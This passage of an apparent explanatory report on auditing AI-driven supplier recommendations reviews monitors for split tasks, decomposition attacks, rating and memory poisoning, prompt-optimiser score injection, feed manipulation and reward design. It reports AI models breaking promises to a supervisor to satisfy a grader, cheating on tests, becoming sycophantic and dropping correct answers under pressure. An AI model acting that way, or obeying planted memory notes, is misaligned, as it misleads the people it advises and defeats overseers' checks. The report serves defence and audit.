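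In Azarafrooz's experiment, a model that read every session in full caught no more attacks than one that judged each session separately, but a model given a selection of the most telling messages caught more. An auditor might likewise do better with a one-page list of linked recommendations than with complete transcripts. Azarafrooz had rewritten the attacks to get past the session-by-session judge, so that judge's 54% partly reflects the experiment's design. There were also only 26 attacks, so each one shifts the rate by about four percentage points.

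A monitor can detect a split task but raise the alarm too early or too late. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. Even with the threshold set to favour timing, the monitor that read the whole conversation achieved this in only 17% of harmful cases, and the best monitor in 50%. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early. Most monitors also raised false alarms, flagging 28 to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

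One result goes against the general pattern. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that read the accumulated conversation caught only 12% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 15% of the other conversations.

### Why most alarms are false

When manipulation is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an organisation's agents handle 1,000,000 task chains (linked sets of requests that serve one decision), and 100 of them are manipulated. The monitor catches 90% of the manipulated chains and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

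| | Manipulated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. In general,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

where *p* is the share of chains that are manipulated, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. At ten minutes per alarm, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A reviewer who has cleared a hundred alarms in a row may also stop reading the next ones carefully.

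Better detection barely helps, since catching all 100 manipulated chains would add only ten real alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% helps much more, because about one alarm in 12 would then be real. The organisation can also monitor only high-risk chains, such as those that end in a contract awarded without competition. If it could identify 10,000 high-risk chains that included all 100 manipulated ones, the original monitor would raise 90 real alarms and 99 false ones.

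The 100 manipulated chains are an assumption, and a firm's own rate could be quite different. Brown and colleagues showed in an experiment that a larger volume of honest work makes detection harder. When they raised the ratio of harmless to attack conversations from 10:1 to 100:1, their monitor caught 66% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for the single-conversation monitor at the same rate.

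The workload is much lighter for a small firm. With 2,000 chains a year, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 20 false alarms, which one person could review in an afternoon. But if manipulation were as rare as in the example, the firm would see a manipulated chain about once in five years, so an alarm alone would be a poor reason to accuse anyone.

### Honest splitting, privacy and separate accounts

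Most task splitting is innocent, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, large jobs need delegating, and a firm may have good reason to keep salary data away from the people comparing software prices. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* warns that an overcautious monitor could interrupt legitimate expert work. Confidential work can stay divided if one trusted reviewer sees a summary of all the pieces.

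Linking records also means watching employees. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and the flagged refusals show that it can send people to human review even when the agent was about to decline. A firm can reduce the intrusion by keeping only the supplier, value, date and purpose of each recommendation, and by deleting these records after a fixed period. Shorter retention makes it easier to avoid detection by spreading requests over a longer time, but the effect may be modest. TwinGate's detection remained effective when its storage could hold only a quarter as many records as there were requests, because it merged similar ones.

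A split task is harder to detect when the pieces come from separate accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who sends each piece from an account that the service cannot connect to the others. The service would see exactly the same requests if several strangers had sent them for unrelated reasons, so no analysis of the requests can tell the two cases apart.

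The service can then stop attacks only by blocking honest people too. If the manipulator gets one attempt at each piece and nothing distinguishes those requests from honest ones, the lowest achievable rate of successful attacks is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

where *B* is the expected number of honest look-alike requests the service blocks and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In one calculation, 91 harmful tasks had 365 pieces between them, and each piece had one honest look-alike. To stop every task, the service would have to block one piece of each, and with them 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%. Repeated attempts make the defender's position worse.

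Sun, Zhao and colleagues also tested ten monitoring policies, including a version of TwinGate, which has the same lead author. The researchers allowed false alarms on at most 1% of honest requests that resembled attacks and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

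A firm can connect the pieces of a task more easily than a public AI service because it can require employees to sign in under their own names. Reliable identity is one of the remedies the researchers list. Signing in doesn't help if the employee uses a personal account with another provider. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details or device, but that is more intrusive, and a firm can't do it with another company's records.

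For purchases, the firm can look at the results instead. Isak and Dressman distinguish harm that ends up only in an attacker's possession from harm left in something the defender controls, which a reviewer can inspect as a whole. The Cedar contracts are in the firm's own accounts, whichever agent or provider recommended them. A quarterly list of spending by supplier would show them together without anyone reading an employee's conversations. The list would arrive after the manager had signed at least one contract, but a June list could still have stopped the September contract.

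## Checking the ratings and rewards used in training

A firm can divide its question fairly, review all the pieces together and still get a slanted recommendation, because the model may have learned in training to favour one kind of supplier. A note in the agent's memory can have the same effect without any retraining, but an auditor can read the note. The auditor can't look up a preference learned in training, so they have to examine the ratings and rewards that produced it and compare the model's answers before and after each update.

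### How votes become scores

Developers often collect ratings by showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and puts the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

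Only the difference between the scores matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 0.41 gives 60%. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose answer A recommends Birch, answer B recommends Cedar, and 60% of honest raters prefer A. Someone who wants Cedar to win adds votes that always go to B. If the added votes make up a share ε of all votes, A's share is 0.6(1 − ε), which falls below half once ε exceeds one sixth. For example, if 1,000 honest votes split 600 to 400, 200 added votes produce a tie, and these are one sixth of the 1,200 total.

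Well before B takes the lead, the extra votes make training favour A less strongly. When they make up 10% of all votes, A still wins with 54%, but the difference in scores has dropped from 0.41 to 0.16.

If a share *p* of honest raters prefers A, the votes tie when ε = 1 − 1/(2*p*).

| Honest raters who prefer A | Share of all votes that produces a tie |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
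| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |

Close questions are therefore the easiest to swing, and the suppliers on a shortlist are often close.

The Bradley-Terry model is an approximation. It gives each answer one score for all raters, so if large firms have good reason to prefer Cedar and small firms to prefer Alder, the score averages their views. It also cannot represent a cycle of preferences. If the raters were split like the three payroll criteria, the model would give all three suppliers the same score.

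### What one user's ratings can do

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model through ratings alone. Their simulated user could write prompts and rate answers, but could not write the answers or access the training system. The user prompted the model so that it sometimes gave a false answer, then upvoted the false answers and downvoted the true ones. The researchers trained the model on a mix of these ratings and ordinary ones.

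The experiments mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, with Qwen 2.5-7B as a check on the results. Both are small, openly available models. In the standard set-up, the manipulator supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings.

| What the ratings promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice questions | Given in answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
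| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

It took far more ratings for the false claims to appear in open answers. In a preliminary run where half of the 10,000 ratings came from the manipulator, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time.

For the financial news, success depended mainly on the number of bad ratings and much less on their share. With 100 bad ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The share matters less here than in the voting example, where it decides the result, because honest ratings of recipes and poems are not votes about the stock market. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that honest feedback mostly pulls the model in unrelated directions and so fails to cancel the bad ratings. An auditor should therefore count the ratings on each subject, since a developer may hold millions of ratings but only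 thirty about payroll suppliers.

The code result is probably the closest to a supplier recommendation. The model had already learned both the secure and the insecure way to write the program, and the ratings only made one of them more likely. The researchers think this is easier than teaching a model something that contradicts what it has learned, but they did not test product recommendations.

The experiment resembles commercial training in that developers update their models using ordinary users' ratings, but it was easier to manipulate. The researchers simulated the rating logs, and no real service has a user who supplies a tenth of its ratings, although the result with 10,000 honest ratings weakens that objection. Commercial developers combine ratings with other signals and may have safeguards that the researchers could not examine.

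The effect also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. This is much weaker than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. Their work is a good reason to check who supplied the ratings, but it doesn't establish that one person could do this to a leading commercial model.

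### When honest ratings shift a model

Ratings can also distort a model even when every rater is sincere. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

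The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings.

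People had upvoted answers they liked, and some of those answers were too agreeable. Nobody was manipulating the ratings, so a check for fake accounts would have found nothing wrong. Yet an employee who already favoured Cedar could have asked a model trained on those ratings for advice, received agreement and passed it to the finance director as an independent opinion.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the standard results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Trials of this kind rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also added to training, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well in them.

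OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

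### When an extra reward changes the goal

OpenAI's mistake involved adding one reward to others, and a mathematical result establishes when this is safe. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Reward shaping means adding bonuses to guide it while it learns.

Klassen's university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the trainer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point whenever it goes forward and back again. With no time limit, it earns more points by circling forever than by reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting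 point.

The trainer can fix this by taking 3 points away for every step back. A loop then costs 2 points, just as it did before the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version. The trainer gives every state *s*, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(*s*) called its potential. For moving from *s* to *s′*, the agent receives the bonus

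$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, or is 1 if they count equally. Over a path from *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s<sub>T</sub>*, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. If the end state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) whichever route the agent takes. They therefore change the value of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount and don't affect which policy is best.

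Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is also harmless. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the trainer knows something more about the task.

An auditor can check this by adding up the discounted bonuses in two complete training runs that start from the same question and end in different recommendations. If the bonuses are harmless, the totals will be equal. If the total is higher in the run that ends with Cedar, the bonuses reward either Cedar or something the agent did on the way there. The auditor should also check whether the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly. For example, an agent that earns a point for every source it cites may learn to pad its reports with citations.

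Unequal totals don't prove wrongdoing, because the trainer may have wanted to add a goal, such as accuracy. But the trainer should then describe it as a goal, so that the overseer can decide whether to accept it.

In preference training, the whole answer usually gets a single score, so there are no intermediate steps over which bonuses could cancel out. A bonus is harmless only if it depends on the question alone, because it then raises *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* equally and leaves their difference unchanged. A bonus for length, a confident tone or naming an established vendor can change which answer scores higher.

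The theorem applies only to the best possible policy. Real training often stops before reaching that policy, so a harmless bonus can still affect what the agent has learned when training ends. The theorem also takes the original reward as given. If that reward already favours Cedar, a harmless bonus will leave the bias in place.

### Why the grader's author has power

When a model is trained to recommend sound suppliers, an automated grader scores its answers. The model may learn to look for sound suppliers, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards sound recommendations, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

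Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, so that the copies would not just imitate AI models described in them.

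Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a programming task that they could finish only by breaking the promise. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, from early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
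|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. The same trend appeared in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, though it was stronger on some tasks than others. Late versions sided with the grader more than early ones did, while choices between the wishes of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

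Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that another organisation had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In one style choice, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards an option by an average of 33 percentage points when it believed the grader preferred that option, and the cheating version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the cheating version.

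The supervisor made the same request in both conditions, and changing what the late model believed about the grader was enough to reverse what it usually did. Whoever defines the grader can therefore redirect such a model on many questions at once, against the wishes of its users and even its developer. For example, if a grading guide gives higher marks to reports that recommend suppliers with many certificates, the model may favour those suppliers even when a finance director asks for the cheapest payroll supplier. This could happen even if the guide's author has never seen a question about payroll.

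The researchers needed thousands of documents and access to training to change the models' beliefs. They did not show that an outsider could do it by publishing false claims about a grader. Their evidence of a trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

Reading a model's reasoning can't reliably replace this test. In scenarios designed to reveal the problem, the o3 versions mentioned a grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy one in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could repeat their measurement during training. A sudden rise might be an early warning that the grader rewards something the developer did not intend, though this use needs further testing. A firm that buys a model can't run the test, but it can ask whether the developer has run it, who can edit the grader and who reviews the edits.

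### Choosing examples and goals instead of rules

Someone may use this power without fully admitting it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some participants reported ten rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to report for them by writing a rule for each number, choosing one of three sets of training examples, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

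| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through chosen training examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let people choose whether to delegate. The results were almost the same. The researchers' explanation is that examples and goals let people profit from cheating without having to state it explicitly.

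The 15% figure calls for caution because it is close to chance. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have chosen that setting about 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead. People also had only a few cents at stake, so the exact percentages won't apply to a supplier contract.

An employee who would never write "always recommend Cedar" might still choose twenty "good" past reports to train the firm's agent, most of them recommending suppliers like Cedar. The auditor would find no instruction to favour any supplier. They should ask who chose the examples, which reports that person chose from and which they left out. They can also ask the person to write down the rule the examples are meant to teach, which makes it harder to deny responsibility for a bias.

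In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for other people or for one of four older language models. People carried out about 25 to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in an income tax reporting task.

Köbis and colleagues then tested three messages meant to stop the models cheating: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting in this task is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They tried each message in two places, the system's standing instructions and the end of the participant's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. Under the other five variants, three of the four models still usually cheated on the die rolls when asked. Only GPT-4, the oldest model, responded well to all six.

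A firm could also add an instruction to every supplier question that forbids the agent from using anything but the listed criteria. This might stop an agent from obeying a biased request, but the experiments did not test whether it can undo a preference learned in training. The researchers also advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do, and recommend always giving people the option to do the task themselves. They did not test either measure as a remedy, although 74% of participants in the later studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

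### Checks on raters and updates

If a firm trains its own agent on employees' ratings, the auditor can inspect the rating log. For each rating, the log should show the account, the date, the subject and any interest the rater has in the outcome. A firm that uses a developer's model can only ask how the developer keeps such records.

Suppose the firm's log has 240 ratings that compare Birch with Cedar. Two hundred employees gave one rating each, 120 for Birch and 80 for Cedar. One other account gave the remaining 40 ratings, a sixth of the total, all for Cedar, which made it a tie at 120 each.

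The auditor can measure this kind of concentration with the effective number of raters,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of ratings from account *i*. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here the result is 32, so the log is as concentrated as if only 32 people had rated equally often, although it contains 201 accounts. The auditor should calculate this for each subject, because a log can look well spread overall while one account dominates the ratings on payroll.

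The firm can also limit each account's influence. If it accepts at most five ratings per account on each subject, Birch wins by 120 to 85 and the effective number of raters rises to 187. But someone with eight accounts could still supply all 40 votes, so the limit works only if the firm knows who is behind each account. The limit also reduces the influence of honest people who rate often, such as a payroll clerk who uses the software every day and may be the best judge of it.

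These checks would not have caught the GPT-4o problem, so the firm also needs to compare the model's answers before and after each update. It should use questions held out of training and save the old version's answers while that version is still available. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change by chance.

Suppose on 200 supplier questions, the new version switches to Cedar 34 times and away from Cedar 10 times. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand updates. The shift could have a legitimate cause, such as newer information about Cedar, so the auditor should ask the developer what changed.

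The questions must cover the subject that worries the auditor, because a general test can miss the change. In one experiment, Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, but its score on a general knowledge test only fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. The firm should also include open questions, since these produced different results from multiple-choice questions. Some questions should mention that the employee already prefers Cedar, to see whether the model just agrees. Payroll specialists should score the answers against known facts, because asking users which version they like would repeat OpenAI's mistake.

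The firm may not know when an update happens. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Repeating the comparison every month, as well as after announced updates, would limit how long a change could go unnoticed.

Filters against manipulation can also remove honest minority views. Suppose ten employees use screen readers, and all of them give low ratings to reports that recommend Cedar because its software doesn't work with their equipment. They disagree with most of their colleagues and always vote the same way, as a group of fake accounts would. A filter that drops raters for disagreeing with the majority would delete the only ratings that reflect this problem. The same filter, applied strictly to the 1,000 honest votes in the first example, would discard 400 of them and leave only votes for A.

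A limit on each account is safer in this respect, because it applies however people voted. Before removing any group of ratings, someone should ask the raters for their reasons and record how the result would change without those ratings. Even if every rating is kept, a single score can hide the ten employees' objection among two hundred other opinions. If the firm keeps a separate score for each group with different needs, the finance director can see that ten people would be unable to use Cedar's software.

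## Checking the feedback and stored preferences a deployed agent acts on

Feedback can also steer an agent without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because it can change the text the model reads. A preference saved in memory enters the context of later sessions. An automatic optimiser can rewrite the agent's standing instructions based on scores. Likes on a social platform affect which posts the agent sees next, and a user's objection becomes part of the context for the next answer.

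An auditor can usually read this feedback, remove it and ask the agent the question again. But the feedback is stored in several places, and clearing one doesn't clear the others.

### Preferences saved in memory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant preferences in people's AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. The button is a link that opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request for the summary the reader expects, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it treats it in later sessions as the reader's own preference.

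Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive were written to put whole passages of marketing copy into memory. Free tools let any website owner add such a button.

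These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many assistants saved the notes or how many recommendations changed as a result. Success varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported tricks no longer worked when Microsoft tried them. The post's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier after clicking one of these buttons is an invented example.

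One of Microsoft's safeguards separates the user's instructions from outside content. These links make that harder because they put text from the company behind them in the box where the user normally types.

Suppose the payroll agent's memory contains three notes.

| Note | Origin | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips must be in French and Dutch | Typed by the payroll manager in January | Keep |
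| Prefer suppliers with a local support desk | Typed by a colleague in April | Ask whether the firm still wants this |
| Cedar is a trusted source on payroll | Link on Cedar's blog, clicked in June | Delete |

Without the middle column, all three notes look like the firm's own preferences. The agent should save the date, the account and the source of the wording with every note. Microsoft advises users to review their stored memories and delete any they don't remember creating. That works for a personal assistant, but an agent that a whole department uses will hold notes from people the auditor has never met.

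Recording where each note came from is easy until the agent condenses several notes into one, which then has several origins. Keeping the notes separate avoids this but uses more of the agent's context. The firm could also require someone to confirm each new note, although this interrupts work and people may get used to clicking "yes". An employee who favours Cedar could still type the third note himself, but the finance director could then see who wrote it and ask him about it.

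Microsoft suggests that security teams also search email and chat logs for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" already in the request. A match means someone may have clicked the link, so the next step is to check that person's stored memories.

The firm can also make preferences expire. With a 90-day limit, the April note would be gone by September, but so would the language requirement, and the agent might then recommend a supplier that can't produce payslips in Dutch. It is safer to have opinions about suppliers expire quickly and to keep requirements until someone changes them. Microsoft recommends clearing memory periodically but did not measure what users lose by doing so.

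To find out whether the notes affected the recommendation, the auditor can ask the supplier question again with the agent's memory empty. An agent's answers vary by chance, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose the auditor asks it 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Notes in memory | Runs that recommend Cedar |
|---|---|
| All three | 15 of 20 |
| None | 6 of 20 |
| Language requirement only | 7 of 20 |

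If memory made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 15 and 6 would occur about once in a hundred such comparisons. The third row matters because an agent with an empty memory doesn't know what the firm needs, so its answer could change for a good reason. If Cedar had won 15 times with only the language requirement in memory, the explanation would probably be that Cedar is good at Dutch payslips. It didn't, so the auditor should suspect the other two notes and test each one separately. The empty-memory answer is useful as a test, but the finance director shouldn't sign a contract based on it, because the agent gave it without knowing the firm's needs.

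### Scores that rewrite the agent's instructions

A prompt optimiser is a program, usually built around a language model, that improves another model's instructions. It tests a set of instructions on sample questions, reads the answers' scores and writes a new version. After several rounds, the firm installs the highest-scoring version. The model hasn't changed, but its instructions may now include, for example, giving more weight to a supplier's certificates.

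The optimiser is vulnerable because it may read the scores and the sample questions together as one text. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that an optimiser could mistake invented scores in its input data for real ones, even when the attacker had no access to the grader. In tests of the resulting prompts on harmful requests, manipulated feedback raised the attack success rate by up to 48 percentage points. A simple attack using invented scores raised it by 23 points. Highlighting parts of the input to help the optimiser tell them apart cut that increase to 7 points without making the prompts less useful. Harmful requests are very different from supplier comparisons, so an auditor can't infer from these figures how far invented scores could tilt a recommendation.

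A few false scores can change which approach an optimiser favours when the real averages are close. Suppose it compares ten past reports that stressed certificates and averaged 6.5 with ten that stressed running costs and averaged 7.0. Two of the certificate reports include text from a supplier's brochure that looks like a score of 10. If the optimiser uses those tens in place of the real scores and the other eight reports still average 6.5, the certificate average rises to 7.2, and the new instructions will favour certificates.

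Highlighting still relies on the optimiser to read its input correctly. A stricter remedy is to store scores in a separate field that only the grading program can write to, and to have ordinary software calculate the averages. Text in a brochure then can't become a score. However, the optimiser can't learn what to fix from a score alone, as it can from a written comment such as "left out the installation fee". The firm can keep comments from named reviewers and exclude everything else. Separate storage doesn't help if the reviewers favour Cedar, so the checks on raters' interests and concentration apply here too.

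The auditor can also compare the old and new instructions line by line and ask about any sentence that names a supplier or adds a criterion. Some slanted instructions will look sensible, since many buyers care about certificates, so it is worth running the same supplier questions under both versions, as the firm would after a model update.

### Likes that change what the agent sees

Some agents manage a social media account or use one to follow news about an industry. *The Like Trap* examines what can happen when the agent likes posts and the platform uses those likes to choose the next ones. In this work, Xing, He and Li (2026) assume that the platform scores each post *p* for a user *u* by

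$$s(u,p) = \text{sim}(u,p)\left(1 + \frac{w}{|L|}\sum_{q \in L}\text{sim}(p,q)\right)$$

where sim(*u*, *p*) measures how closely the post matches the user's profile, *L* is the set of posts the user liked most recently, sim(*p*, *q*) measures how alike two posts are, and *w* is the weight given to likes, normally 1.

Suppose an ordinary post about payroll law has a similarity of 0.80 to the agent's profile, and a post promoting Cedar has 0.70. Before the agent has liked anything, the ordinary post ranks higher. The agent then likes several posts that resemble the promotional one. If the promotional post has an average similarity of 0.95 to the liked posts and the ordinary post has 0.60, their scores are

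$$0.70 \times 1.95 \approx 1.37 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.80 \times 1.60 = 1.28$$

The promotional post now ranks higher, although it matches the profile less well. If the agent likes it too, similar posts gain a further advantage. A manipulator can exploit this by publishing some posts that match the profile closely and others that match it less and less.

There is a limit to how far the feed can drift. Likes can at most double a planted post's score when *w* is 1, and they raise the scores of ordinary posts as well. Under simplifying assumptions, Xing and colleagues prove that a planted post must have a profile similarity of at least

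$$\frac{\sigma_\star}{2 - \sigma_\star^2}$$

where σ<sub>★</sub> is the similarity of the last ordinary post that would make the platform's shortlist. If that is 0.80, the minimum is about 0.59.

The researchers tested the idea on a simplified version of OASIS, a social media simulator. They used 50 user profiles, 2,000 ordinary posts and, for each profile, 200 planted posts in five stages of decreasing similarity. Agents based on six models saw ten posts per round for 400 rounds. Posts from the last stage first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts reached the shortlist when similarity to the profile alone would not have got them there. The feed shifted even with GPT-5.4-nano, which liked planted posts about as often as ordinary ones.

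The researchers also tested OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can connect to their accounts. They started a new session in every round, so the agent remembered nothing from the previous one. Planted posts still took up a large share of its feed because the platform keeps the record of likes, so clearing the agent's memory would not remove the slant. To check for the slant, the auditor has to repeat the research from a new account with no likes, or from a fixed list of publications.

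Xing and colleagues tested this on a simulated platform that left out other users' reactions and the age of posts, and they assumed that the manipulator knew the user's profile. Commercial platforms combine many signals and keep their formulas secret. The experiment also measured only the feed and the likes, not whether the agents went on to make different decisions. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) found that one-sided sets of posts changed the decisions of some open-weight models but had no significant effect at full length on three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent.

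The simplest precaution is to stop an agent from liking posts while it researches a purchase. This has almost no downside if the agent only needs to read. If the agent also runs the firm's social media account, it needs to like posts there, so the firm should give it a separate account for research. The research account will show more irrelevant posts because the platform has less data on what the agent is looking for.

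### Objections during a conversation

Suppose the agent recommends Alder. The employee replies that Cedar is surely better, repeats this until the agent agrees, and forwards only the last answer. The finance director receives a recommendation of Cedar, with reasons, and no sign that the agent first chose Alder.

Models seem to acquire this weakness in the later stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found that the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before those stages and present in every version after them.

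Older models often gave in when users disagreed with them. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six of them, including GPT-4.1 and o3, whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the user then disagreed, the models abandoned a correct verdict in 13 to 27.5% of trials, on average about three times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers.

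For newer models, the rate depends mostly on the question. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed three times for a wrong answer or for the user's own position. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with the model adopting that answer or position, excluding those where it agreed from the start.

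| Type of question | Model adopted the user's position |
|---|---|
| Facts that are easy to check | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue disproves the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where disproving it takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The models rarely gave up an answer they could work out. On the harder puzzles, they conceded in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they couldn't. Many of these concessions therefore look more like reliance on someone who sounds certain than like flattery.

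Parts of a supplier recommendation resemble several rows of the table. The agent can look up Alder's monthly price. Working out which supplier is cheapest over five years means combining many figures, so the agent may be easier to sway on that. It can't look up whether support matters more than price. The 77% figure comes from people's decisions about their own lives, where going along with them may be reasonable. In the payroll case, the finance director makes the decision, so that reason for agreeing with the employee doesn't apply.

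Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models on scripted scenes and found that newer models gave way to pressure less. In a scene fairly close to a supplier contract, a shopkeeper wants to sign a five-year lease at three and a half times last month's revenue and asks the model to say it will work. Seven of the nine OpenAI models released in 2026 held firm there and in every other scene but one. In that one, a student is leaving nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop, and all nine eventually withdrew their warnings, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Most models that gave way in that scene apologised for having warned the student but did not endorse the plan. Parikh wrote the scenes, kept some because models disagreed on them, and ran each only twice per model, so the results are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent gives way at work.

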